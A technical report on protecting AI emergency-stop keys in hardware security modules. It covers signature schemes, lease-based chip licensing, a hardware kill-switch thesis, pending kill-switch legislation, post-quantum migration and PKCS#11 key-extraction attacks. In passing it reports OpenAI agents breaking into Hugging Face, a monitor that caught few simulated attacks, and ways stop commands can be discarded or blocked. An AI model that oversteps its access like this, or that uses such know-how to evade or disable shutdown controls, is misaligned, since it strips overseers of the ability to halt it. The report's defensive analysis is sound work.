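# Hardware security modules for emergency-stop keys: protections, known weaknesses and speed

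## What an emergency-stop key does and what a hardware security module adds

An emergency-stop key, or stop key, is a cryptographic key that lets its holder halt AI systems. The holder uses it to sign a short stop command, and the servers or chips that run the AI accept the signature as proof of authority and stop computing. A hardware security module is a dedicated device, usually a plug-in card or a networked box, that stores keys and uses them inside a protected enclosure. Banks use such modules to check card PINs, and certificate authorities use them to sign the certificates behind secure websites. A stop key is at least as attractive to a thief as the keys banks and certificate authorities protect this way, because a thief could use it to shut down an entire fleet of machines.

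The owner of a stop key must also worry, more than a bank does, that the key will be unavailable when it is needed. Someone may need it at night, after years without use, and find that the module has erased it or that too few of the people who must approve its use are awake. A false stop is a halt that nobody with authority ordered. A blocked stop is an authorized halt that the operator cannot sign, send or get accepted in time. Many precautions against one of these failures make the other more likely.

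### How a machine recognizes a genuine command

Stop commands use public-key signatures. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The public key is easy to compute from the private key, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. The signer combines the message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. A server then checks the signature using the message and the public key. If an attacker changes even one character of the message, the check fails. Because the servers need to store nothing secret, 10,000 of them can hold the public key, and an attacker who breaks into one learns nothing that would help to sign.

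ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, is a widely used scheme of this kind. The private key is a number d. The public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed, published point on a curve. To sign, the device turns the message into a number z, draws a fresh random number k, takes r as the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (z + rd)/k, with all the arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and checks that its horizontal coordinate is r. This check doesn't use the private key, but s depends on it, so anyone who learns the k behind a single signature can compute d = (sk − z)/r. A signing device with poor random numbers therefore leaks its key to the public through its signatures, even if its physical protection is strong.

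A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key to sign exactly this message, but not when they signed it or whether they had the right to. An attacker who recorded last year's stop command could send it again, and the signature would still verify. A stop command therefore needs a target, an expiry time, and either a counter that only goes up or a nonce, which is a random number used only once.

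### From the decision to the halt

The running example in this report is an invented operator with 10,000 servers. It keeps its stop key in two modules at two sites. Any three of five named approvers can release a signature, and each module can produce 1,000 signatures a second.

A stop starts when somebody notices that an AI system is doing something dangerous and a person in authority decides to halt it. Much of the delay comes from doubt about whether the alarm is real, and an operator can decide in advance how to handle that doubt. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's responders must pause the suspect activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. The company's stated goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.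 A key that needs three human approvals would not fit an autonomous shutdown unless the approvers signed a command beforehand and left it where the automation could send it.

Next, three of the five approvers give their approval by identifying themselves to the module, typically each with a smart card or similar token. The signing host, the one computer with permission to send requests to the module, then assembles the command and passes it in, usually through PKCS#11, the most widely used standard set of commands for such devices. The module checks the approvals and the key's settings, computes the signature and returns it. An ordinary module signs whatever bytes it receives without interpreting them, so an intruder on the signing host could show the approvers a routine test message and submit a real stop command in its place, or let them approve a real stop and submit gibberish.

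A single command addressed to the whole fleet needs one signature. If each server supplies its own nonce, each needs its own signature. One module then takes ten seconds to sign for all 10,000 servers, and two modules working in parallel take five.

The signed command then has to reach the servers. It does not need to be secret, and an attacker cannot alter it without invalidating the signature, so it can travel by any route, even one the attacker controls. But an attacker who controls the route can discard the command, and a server that never receives it keeps running as before.

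The receiver (the server, chip or controller that carries out the halt) verifies the signature against its stored copy of the public key, then checks the target, the expiry time and the counter or nonce. The stored copy needs protection even though it is not secret, because an attacker who replaces it with their own public key can issue commands that the receiver will accept, and the operator's commands will fail. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring the public key into the chip in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip, because a key written after manufacture could be wrong by accident or by design. Nobody can later move such a chip to a key that the factory did not include, which makes losing the matching private key much more serious.

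Finally, the receiver halts the work by ending the running jobs, disabling the accelerators (the chips that do most of the computing) or cutting their power. Axios points out that a strong AI system can't be shut off at a single point because it runs across many computers. If the command reaches only 9,900 of the 10,000 servers, the operator still has to find and stop the other 100.

### What the module adds to a key file

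On this path, the module protects the signing and, if its settings require several approvers, part of the approval. It does not protect the decision, the network or the receivers.

The module's boundary is its enclosure, which contains a processor, memory and a random-number generator. Everything else, including the signing host, is outside the boundary. Better models also have sensors inside that detect drilling, probing or abnormal temperature. When the sensors detect tampering, the module erases its keys, which engineers call zeroization. The owner can set a key as non-exportable, which means that the module signs requests with the key but never releases it in readable form.

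When a key is stored as a file on an ordinary server, any administrator, or any intruder with an administrator's rights, can copy it in a second without changing the original. The copy still works after the operator has removed the intruder, and more copies may sit in forgotten backups. An intruder who takes over a module's signing host can submit requests for as long as the access lasts and the approval rules allow, but cannot take the key away.

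For most keys, the main reason to buy a hardware security module is to prevent an intruder from copying the key. This protection matters less for an emergency-stop key, because one signature is enough to halt the fleet. An intruder with one minute of access can do that damage by getting a single fleet-wide command signed, without taking the key. Keeping the key in the module still prevents the intruder from signing a second false stop the following week, and the operator need not replace the public key in 10,000 receivers. The most important protection against a single improper signature is control over the key's use: which computer may send requests, how many people must approve them, and what those people see before approving.

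The key file also has one advantage, which is that it is easy to copy. In an afternoon and at no cost, its owner can put copies in a safe, at a second site and with a lawyer, so the key would survive a fire at the first site. A module is designed to make copying hard. An owner who buys one and never arranges a second depends on a single electronic device to turn an authorized order into a halt.

### Three designs, and what the loss of the module does in each

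The key described so far signs commands to stop. A key can instead sign permissions to run, or sign only restarts. The choice determines what happens when the module fails.

| What the key signs | If the module is lost | If a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| Stop commands | Servers keep running, and the operator cannot sign a stop | The thief can halt the fleet |
| Leases (permissions to run for a limited time) | Everything halts as the current leases run out | The thief can keep machines running against the operator's will |
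| Restarts | Stopping still works, and halted machines stay halted for longer | The thief can undo a stop |

If an operator loses the module that holds the key for stop commands, the servers behave as before. Unless somebody tests the module, the operator may not discover the loss until an emergency.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Joey Forzani's senior thesis at Princeton (2026), describes the receiving end of such a design. Forzani added a small circuit to a graphics processor, the usual type of AI accelerator. The circuit watches data on its way from the processor's cache to memory. A trusted monitor outside the processor sends a 64-byte trigger, and when the circuit detects an authentic one, it disables or throttles computation. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model, and it has no software interface through which they could switch it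 off. Forzani verified the design in register-transfer-level code, the description from which engineers produce a chip, for two processor designs called TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Checking a trigger on the chip took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at a billion cycles a second, which adds practically nothing to the time of a halt. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of the processor's area. These results come from a hardware description, so they do not cover the physical attacks a manufactured chip would face.

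Forzani's trigger uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme in which sender and receiver hold the same secret key, rather than a public-key signature. It also uses a counter to prevent replay. A hardware security module can protect the sender's copy of the key, but the chip holds another copy, and anyone who extracts it can compose valid triggers. If all the chips in a fleet had the same secret, extracting it from one chip would be enough to cause a false stop everywhere. Forzani also confirmed "toggle semantics", which suggests that the same kind of message turns computation off and on again. In that case, a stolen key could also reverse a genuine stop.

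Another experiment in the thesis addresses the problem of discarded commands. Forzani encoded the trigger's bytes in natural-language sentences so that the command could reach the processor disguised as ordinary text. A statistical test of the text's predictability detected the sentences, so this method does not solve the problem of hiding a stop command from an adversary who filters the traffic.

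A lease avoids the difficulty, because discarding messages does an attacker no good when the machine halts without them. Petrie chose a lease for this reason. There is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to stolen chips in an unknown place, physically shielded and off the internet. Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks through each AI chip, every one of them in charge of some simple but necessary function, such as an addition or the routing of data. Each block works through a cycle:

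1. The block generates a 128-bit nonce and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authorizer.
2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid for that nonce only.
3. The block verifies the licence with its hardwired public key and raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
4. Every authorized operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops performing its function.

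The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that has been switched off will not run again without a new licence. Petrie's scheme is therefore both a lease and a lock on restarts. It counts operations rather than hours, as an ordinary lease would, so an idle chip does not use up its permission. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator. The design uses many blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them.

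Other designs concentrate enforcement in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, describes both Petrie's scattered blocks and a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. The single processor is something like a security module at the receiving end, and an attacker has only one enclosure to defeat. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar design in which chips would need an "operating license" to run. Axios reports the think tank's caution that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts at circumvention.

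Leases put heavy demands on the signing side. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed all the authorizing keys would permanently disable the chips, while one who stole them could issue unlimited licences and make the off-switch worthless. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places to protect against destruction. The recommended protections against theft are a quorum (a rule that several parties must cooperate to use the key) and different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie recommends certified hardware security modules and physical access controls against both threats. These recommendations conflict somewhat, since every additional backup gives a thief another target.

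A lease also can't stop a server until it expires. If each lease lasts for a time L and receivers renew at a shorter interval R, a receiver that stops getting renewals runs on for between L − R and L, whether the operator withheld the renewal on purpose or the module broke down. With 24-hour leases renewed every 12 hours, the operator has at least 12 hours to repair a dead module before the first server halts, but a deliberate halt also takes at least 12 hours to begin and up to 24 to finish. No choice of L and R guarantees more time for repairs without also delaying the start of a deliberate halt. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop the chips. That seems sensible for stolen or diverted hardware, but it is far too slow for an AI system that is already attacking something. An operator who wants a halt within minutes needs either leases of minutes,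 with a signing service that hardly ever fails, or a stop command alongside the lease.

In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day. That makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. The five-year total in the same footnote fits ten thousand blocks per chip better, which would multiply the load by ten. At a thousand blocks per chip, and assuming eight accelerators per server, the illustrative operator's fleet would need about 1,850 signatures a second. Its two modules can produce 2,000 together, so if one failed, the other could not keep up and chips would begin to halt. After a power cut, all 80 million blocks would need a licence before the fleet was fully back, which would take eleven hours at 2,000 a second. Designers could reduce the load by letting one signature cover many nonces, but each block would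 need some extra circuitry. With one lease per server instead, the two modules together could restart the fleet in five seconds.

Another design requires a key only to sign restarts, so anyone near a switch can stop the machines without one. Factories have long used the same idea, with a red button within everyone's reach and a reset that takes a deliberate act. Losing the module can lengthen an outage but cannot block a stop. False stops are easy, however, because the cryptography does nothing to prevent them. The design suits an operator who can tolerate an unnecessary halt and replace a lost key within hours.

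### Why ordinary practice favours one kind of failure

For decades, module makers and their customers have worked on protecting keys whose theft is worse than their loss. A bank that loses a key can restore a backup after an interruption, but it may not discover for months that a criminal has stolen one. The standard precautions therefore prevent the module from signing whenever there is doubt. The key cannot leave the module, and the module locks after too many wrong PINs, erases itself when its sensors trip, and signs nothing until enough people have approved.

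A key that signs stop commands can fail disastrously by signing a false stop or by being unavailable to sign a real one. The usual precautions guard well against false stops, but each adds a way for a real stop to fail, such as a faulty temperature sensor, a forgotten PIN or an approver who left the company last spring. In a lease design, the same precautions can instead cause an unwanted stop, because a module that erases its keys on a false alarm starts a countdown to a halt of every receiver. An operator who buys a module with its default settings has therefore chosen which risk to favor, perhaps without knowing it.

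False stops can be very expensive. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, argues in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* that kill switches "create single points of failure". The company has strong commercial reasons to object, since it would have to build any mandatory switch, but its point is correct for a single stop key for a large fleet. Anyone who captures that key can take down every service that depends on the fleet. Senator Rand Paul raised a related worry in September 2026, when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

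Operators notice a false stop within seconds and can begin to recover, but a fault that blocks a real stop can go unnoticed for years. I think that is a reason to put more effort into finding such faults than is usual for hardware security modules, though how far to relax secrecy in return depends on what the fleet is doing.

### What the law would require, and what developers have disclosed

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill numbered H.R. 9917 and dated 23 July 2026, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the technical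 capability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order any of these actions. The definition includes sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, so deliberately destroying a stop key to prevent an ordered halt would probably count. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

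The bill in U.S. Congress sets deadlines for some steps, such as 15 days for reporting an incident, but none for the halt itself. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating records, notify users and confirm compliance, all "as soon as practicable". The bill has no provisions on keys, signatures or custody, which would fit naturally in the voluntary shutdown standards due from the department within 180 days of enactment. Under a clause that may matter a good deal to anyone who runs a module, a technical defect that causes a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company could discover that its only module had erased the stop key, take three weeks to replace it, and owe no penalty.

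The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, and that Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced it with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January. The bill tracker PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists twelve cosponsors up to 19 October and no roll-call votes. A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Paul objected, which blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

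Developers have disclosed more about detecting suspicious behaviour than about who has the authority to stop it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described automated monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert staff. Axios reports that in a test with 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught only 8 of them in every one of ten trials. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Neither description covers who holds the keys used to order a halt, or where they are kept. A search found no AI developer that has published how it holds stop keys, though the search was narrow and a company's own security documents may contain this information.

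## Creating and backing up a key that cannot be read out

An operator should generate the stop key inside the module that will use it, so that no earlier copies exist. If an administrator creates the key on a laptop and imports it, the module protects only the imported copy, and nobody can later prove that the laptop and its backups hold no others. The strength of a key generated in the module still depends on the module's random numbers and firmware. For example, a firmware flaw called ROCA caused some devices to generate RSA private keys that outsiders could work out from the public keys.

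### The attributes that keep a key inside

When the signing host requests a new key pair through PKCS#11, it supplies a list of attributes, which are settings that stay with the key. Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an online edition of the PKCS#11 text, defines five attributes that determine whether a private key can leave the module.

| Attribute | Setting for a stop key | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
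|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | True | The module won't reveal the key in readable form | The key may leave in encrypted form |
| Extractable | False | No standard command can wrap the key for export | The maker's own backup system may copy it |
| Always-sensitive | True | The key has been sensitive since its creation | Encrypted copies may exist |
| Never-extractable | True | The key has never been open to standard wrapping | The maker's backup system may have copied it |
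| Wrap-with-trusted | True, if the key has to be extractable | Only wrapping keys marked as trusted can wrap it | Somebody may mishandle the trusted keys |

A stop key marked "sensitive" can still leave the module if it is also marked "extractable". It leaves wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key. An intruder who can export the wrapped key and make the module decrypt it with that other key will recover the stop key. Extractable should therefore be set to false when the key is created.

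Setting the extractable attribute to false after the key is created does not remove copies already made. An administrator could create the key as extractable, wrap a copy, and then change the setting. The sensitive and extractable attributes would then look right, but the copy would still exist. The never-extractable attribute would show that the key was once extractable, because it would stay false for the rest of the key's life. The module maintains this attribute itself, and no program can supply its value.

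Wrap-with-trusted matters to an owner who needs an extractable key, perhaps to move it to another maker's module. Both the standard and Alibaba Cloud, which rents out modules, set it to false by default. Alibaba Cloud also sets sensitive, the weaker protection, to true by default.

Even with wrap-with-trusted switched on, somebody has to create the trusted wrapping keys and look after them, and Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, complain that the standard gives no guidance on how. They propose three roles:

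- Normal users, the accounts that applications use, may issue every command.
- Key managers create the wrapping keys. They never let those keys encrypt or decrypt data, and never wrap them under other keys.
- The security officer, who administers the module, marks only the key managers' keys as trusted.

Focardi and Luccio modelled these rules in Tamarin, a program that proves security properties automatically. They found that an attacker with full control of a normal user's account could not obtain the protected keys, provided the other two roles followed the rules. The model covers a core subset of PKCS#11, so a real module may accept commands that the proof does not cover. The attacker could still request signatures, which is the more urgent danger with a stop key.

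Manufacturers also add their own attributes. Thales' *PKCS #11 Attributes* describes an "export" attribute on ProtectServer modules that lets one key wrap another, much like the standard wrapping permission, except that only the security officer can set it.

### Attestation and the public key in the receivers

An operator can read the attributes back through the signing host, but an intruder who controls the host can fake the result. Many modules therefore offer key attestation, in which the module signs a statement containing the public key and its attributes, using a separate key that the maker has certified. An auditor checks the statement on another computer, using the maker's public key. The auditor also has to confirm that the statement comes from the operator's own module, because an attacker could present a genuine statement from a module bought elsewhere.

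PKCS#11 does not let a program make a non-extractable key extractable again, so a valid attestation that a key is non-extractable stays true. The attestation cannot rule out copies made by the maker's backup system, because the never-extractable attribute records whether the key was ever marked extractable, not how many copies exist. It also depends on the maker keeping its certification key secret, since anyone who stole that key could attest to a stop key that had never been in a module.

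The operator then installs the public key in the receivers. It is safest to copy the key from the attested statement, since an intruder on the signing host could substitute a different one. The operator should confirm that a few receivers accept a signed test command before installing the key in the rest. If the chips will carry the key in ROM, as Petrie proposes, the operator should also restore the backup once before sending the design to the factory, because the chips can't be corrected afterwards.

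### Where the copies are

"The key never leaves the module" often means that it never leaves unencrypted. Entrust and Thales, two large manufacturers, both let users copy a key even though no program can read it.

Entrust's nShield modules belong to a "Security World", a group of modules that share a master key. The stop key sits in an encrypted file on the signing host, which loads the file into a module to get a signature. According to Entrust's manual, an attribute called "private" determines how the module protects the key. If it is true, somebody must present a set of smart cards to load the key. If it is false, only the master key protects the stop key, so any module in the group can load it without a card. Requiring cards can block a stop if they are missing, but loading the key without them makes it easier for an intruder on the host to issue a false stop.

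Thales' Luna modules keep the stop key in their own memory. To copy it, the owner gives a second module or a backup device the same domain secret as the first. The first module can then encrypt the key and transfer it to the second, a process engineers call cloning.

If the signing host's disk dies, a Luna module still has the key, but an nShield owner loses it unless there is a copy of the key file. If a false tamper alarm makes a module erase its memory, an nShield owner can use the administrator cards to load the master key into a new module and keep using the existing file, while a Luna owner needs a clone of the key. A thief can get the nShield file from an ordinary backup tape but needs a module with the master key to use it. Cloning a key from a Luna module requires the domain secret, a compatible module and the right to log in to the original. The administrator cards and the domain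 secret therefore deserve nearly as much protection as the stop key itself, but they usually sit in a safe or a drawer with no tamper sensors.

### How many copies to make

An example with invented numbers helps weigh the safety of extra copies against the added risk of theft. Suppose each module has a 4% chance of being out of order in an emergency, independently of the others, and a further 1% chance exists that something disables all of them at once, such as a firmware fault or the loss of a shared set of cards. Suppose also that each copy adds 0.1% to the yearly chance of theft.

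| Modules holding the key | Chance that none can sign | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The second module removes most of the risk of a blocked stop. The third adds as much exposure to theft as the second did but barely reduces that risk further, because the remaining danger is that the modules all fail from the same cause. An operator would do better to make the second module less like the first, with different cards, a different building and perhaps a different maker.

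Cloning generally works only between modules from the same maker, but the operator can avoid it by generating a separate key in each module and setting receivers to accept a signature from any of them. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) suggests this for signature schemes whose keys an owner may not export, and it also works with ordinary keys. The illustrative operator would install two public keys in each server, one for each module. Neither private key would leave its module, the modules could come from different makers, and after a theft the operator could withdraw one key and keep the other. A thief still needs only one of the two keys to cause a false stop, so the risk from theft is about the same as with two copies of one key. For a new installation, this looks better than cloning unless the receivers have no room for a second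 public key.

### Algorithms for receivers that may run for years

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could compute the private key from the public key for most signature schemes now in use. The attacker would need only a public key from one receiver, so the module's enclosure and attributes would not protect the key. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, lists RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) as vulnerable.

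No quantum computer can yet break the public-key schemes that NIST plans to retire. NIST finalized its timetable on 27 October 2026 and will deprecate the schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, as MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports. Data owners can still choose to use a deprecated scheme at their own risk, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), but a disallowed scheme is prohibited. The most sensitive federal systems must move to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. These dates don't bind a private AI company, but a chip that leaves the factory in 2027 with a fixed public key could easily still be running in 2035.

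Signatures are less urgent than encryption in one respect. An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it in ten years, but a forged stop command is useless if the receivers no longer accept the old key. How soon the operator must act therefore depends on whether it can replace the public key in its receivers.

The figures below come from Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. Processor times are multiples of the time for ML-DSA-44. This is the smallest version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme that NIST standardized in 2024.

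| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time | Verification time | Quantum-resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 0.15 | 1.3 | No |
| RSA-2048 | 272 | 256 | 80 | 0.4 | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| LMS (about a million signatures) | 48 | 1,112 | 2.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 | 40 | Yes |

ECDSA signatures on the usual 256-bit curve are as small as Ed25519's. But an Ed25519 signer derives the one-time number k from the key and the message, so a weak random-number generator cannot leak the key through signatures. RSA signatures are quick to verify, but the signer must first put the message into a fixed format called padding. An operator who chooses RSA should allow the key to sign only with a standard padding. This precaution is relevant to the 2026 RSA forgery covered in the next section.

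The size of ML-DSA hardly matters for servers, since 10,000 signatures take up only 24 megabytes. Size would matter in Petrie's design, in which each of 10,000 blocks on a chip has its own hardwired public key. Those keys would take up 13 megabytes of ROM per chip with ML-DSA-44, compared with a third of a megabyte with Ed25519.

Cloudflare considers ML-DSA the best all-round quantum-resistant signature scheme standardized so far, and expects its potential successors to arrive too late for the first migration. Signing with ML-DSA doesn't require a record of earlier signatures, so an owner can safely restore the key from a backup. ML-DSA is therefore the natural choice for a receiver with a fixed public key, if the operator can get a module that supports signing with it. Where the operator can update the receivers, Ed25519 or ECDSA is adequate for now, but the receivers should already contain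 code that verifies ML-DSA signatures.

During a change from one signature scheme to another, receivers could hold a key for each. If they accept either signature, an attacker who breaks the weaker scheme can cause a false stop. If they require both, the failure of either key blocks a real stop.

### Why LMS and XMSS suit rare signing

LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. To sign a single digit from 0 to 15, the signer starts with a secret number, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the digit 9, the signer releases the value reached after nine hashes. The verifier hashes it six more times and checks that it matches the published result. Nobody can work back from the released value to sign an 8, but anyone can hash it once more to sign a 10. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum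 that falls when a digit rises, so a forger who raised the digit would have to reverse a hash to sign the new checksum.

A real signature uses one such chain for each digit of the message's fingerprint, and the signer can safely use a set of chains only once. If the signer signs two messages with the same chains, an attacker can start from the earlier released value on each chain, which makes it feasible to forge a signature on a third message. LMS and XMSS therefore combine many one-time keys into a tree of hashes whose root is the public key. The signer keeps a counter, called the state, that records which one-time keys it has used.

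The LMS version in the table has 2^20 (about 1.05 million) one-time keys. A fleet-wide stop command uses one, so monthly drills would never exhaust them. If each server needs a signature on its own nonce, halting 10,000 servers uses 10,000 keys, and monthly drills would use up the supply in less than nine years. Leases are impractical, because renewing one for each of those servers every 12 hours would use up the supply in 52 days.

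Wiggers (2026) suggests warning the user when few signatures remain and having them explicitly acknowledge the warning. The suggestion appears in *Hash-based Signatures*, a draft guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. For a stop key, the warning should appear during a drill so that it doesn't come as a surprise in an emergency.

Restoring a backup is dangerous because it can set the counter back. Suppose the operator copies the key and its state when the counter is at 40, signs twelve monthly drills, and then loses the module. The restored copy starts again at 40 and signs its next drill with a one-time key that the lost module used a year earlier. Anyone who recorded both commands may be able to forge a real stop. Receivers could reject any signature whose number isn't higher than the last one they received. This would defeat the forgery,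 but it would also block genuine commands from the restored module until its counter caught up. Copying a virtual machine that holds the key has the same effect.

Under NIST SP 800-208, by Cooper and colleagues, only a hardware module may generate these keys and sign with them. The module's physical security must reach at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such devices, or in its predecessor. The module must save the new counter value before it releases a signature, so that a power cut wastes a one-time key instead of causing the module to use one twice. The module may not export the private key, even in encrypted form. Thales TCT's *Quantum-Resistant Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* confirms that compliant owners cannot clone these keys to other modules for redundancy.

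To keep signing after losing a module, an operator can put separate keys in separate modules, as described above, or divide one key among them. Cooper and colleagues give an example for 10,000 signatures. One module creates a top-level key, and each of two modules creates ten lower-level keys. The top-level key signs all twenty. Each lower-level key can sign 1,024 messages, so either module could produce all 10,000 signatures alone. After that, losing the top-level key matters only if the operator wants more lower-level keys. The US National Security Agency does not approve this multi-tree variant for national security systems, according to *CNSA 2.0 Update Part 3*, a post by the cryptographic software maker wolfSSL.

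The ban on export has critics. One reviewer in IETF's *Hash-based Signatures*, the review record of Wiggers' draft, calls these schemes "useless" without a secure way to back up a key or move it between devices. NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS* acknowledges the complaints and promises a revision that would permit export with safeguards. ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), the abstract for a talk on that revision, admits the limits made the signatures "much less practical to use".

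The reviewer's verdict seems too harsh for a stop key. An operator with two modules and two public keys in every receiver needs no backup, at least until one module fails. The remaining module is then irreplaceable if the receivers cannot accept a new public key, and Wiggers notes that many small devices keep their public keys in ROM or fuses. An operator with such receivers should install three or four public keys at the factory and store the spare modules unused. Wiggers expects these keys to serve for 10 to 20 years or more, so the spares may be in storage for a long time, and a module is more likely to fail there than a simpler medium such as a CD.

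SLH-DSA also relies on hashes but has no counter, so an owner can safely restore a key from a backup. Signing is slow, however. If a module took a millisecond for an ML-DSA signature and Cloudflare's ratios held, SLH-DSA-128s would take 14 seconds, which is tolerable for one fleet-wide command but too slow for 10,000 separate ones. In 2026 NIST published a draft of smaller versions for keys that sign at most 2^24 times, about 17 million. Cloudflare lists one with signatures half the size and a signing time 7 million times that of ML-DSA. On the same assumption, it would take almost two hours to sign a stop command, so it is suitable only for commands that the operator signs in advance.

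### Which certified modules can sign

A module may support ML-DSA years before its certificate covers the algorithm. Entrust's *Provide NIST Approved Post-Quantum Algorithms In Future-Ready HSMs* (2025) announced that nShield firmware could generate ML-DSA keys and sign with them. Four months later, Security Informed (2025) reported that the algorithms had passed NIST's tests, but Entrust had only submitted the firmware for certification of the module as a whole. That certification is slow. OpenSSL, a widely used software library, released ML-DSA support in April 2025 and got its certificate in November 2026.

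Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted how many products had completed this process. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, 23 covered ML-DSA or ML-KEM, which is a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on encryption keys and cannot sign anything. Seventeen of the 23 were for software and six for hardware security modules. Fourteen covered ML-DSA, and eight of those were for software, so the other six must be the hardware modules. The eight software records cover seven products, because one has two certificates. These software products could serve on the receiving side, where a server only has to verify signatures.

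Some of the six in Hurst's count may be unable to sign, because NIST tests key generation, signing and verification separately, and a record may list ML-DSA for verification alone. The makers' announcements help a little. Crypto4A (2026) claims Level 3 validation for a module that supports every quantum-resistant algorithm NIST has approved. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* gives certificate number 5450 for the Luna T7 and reports that version 7.15.1 passed the tests for ML-DSA and LMS, but it also describes that version as a coming release, so the certificate may not cover it. A buyer can check whether a module can sign by reading the security policy that NIST publishes with each certificate, which should list ML-DSA key generation and signature generation as approved services for the exact firmware version on the device.

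## Attacks that use only the module's permitted commands

A certificate shows that a module performs each approved command correctly, but not that the commands are safe in combination. An intruder who controls the signing host can send any command the host's account is allowed to use, in any order. Researchers have found sequences of permitted commands that defeat a module. The enclosure and its sensors don't prevent these attacks, because they don't require physical access to the module.

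Some sequences of permitted commands extract the stop key, so the intruder can still use it after losing access to the host. A method researchers demonstrated in September 2026 leaves the key in the module but lets the intruder collect enough of the module's responses to forge signatures later. Permitted commands can also delete a stop key or use it up, which prevents a real stop.

### How wrapping and decryption together release a key

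Programs have ordinary reasons to wrap (encrypt) keys and to decrypt messages, but in 2003 Jolyon Clulow pointed out that PKCS#11 allowed one key to do both jobs. An attacker could have the module wrap a protected key under such a key, then submit the result for decryption as if it were a message. The module would return the protected key unencrypted.

The attack works because a module that decrypts something cannot distinguish a key from any other data, as Focardi and Luccio explain. No command breaks a rule, and the protected key is still marked "sensitive" after the attacker has read it. The official PKCS#11 usage guide states that a sensitive key "will always remain sensitive", which is true of the setting but does not mean that the key stays secret.

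An attacker can also plant a wrapping key whose value they already know. If one of the module's keys can be used both to encrypt data and to import other keys, the attacker can encrypt a key of their own with it and then import that key. They can then use a laptop to decrypt anything the module exports under the planted key.

Forbidding any key from having two conflicting roles at once is not enough, because PKCS#11 lets users change roles. An attacker can switch one role off before switching the other on, or import the same key twice and give each copy a different role. The copies can also be in different modules that share a wrapping key, with one copy wrapping in the first module and the other decrypting in the second. An auditor who checked each module separately would find no key with conflicting roles, so an operator with two linked modules should have them audited together.

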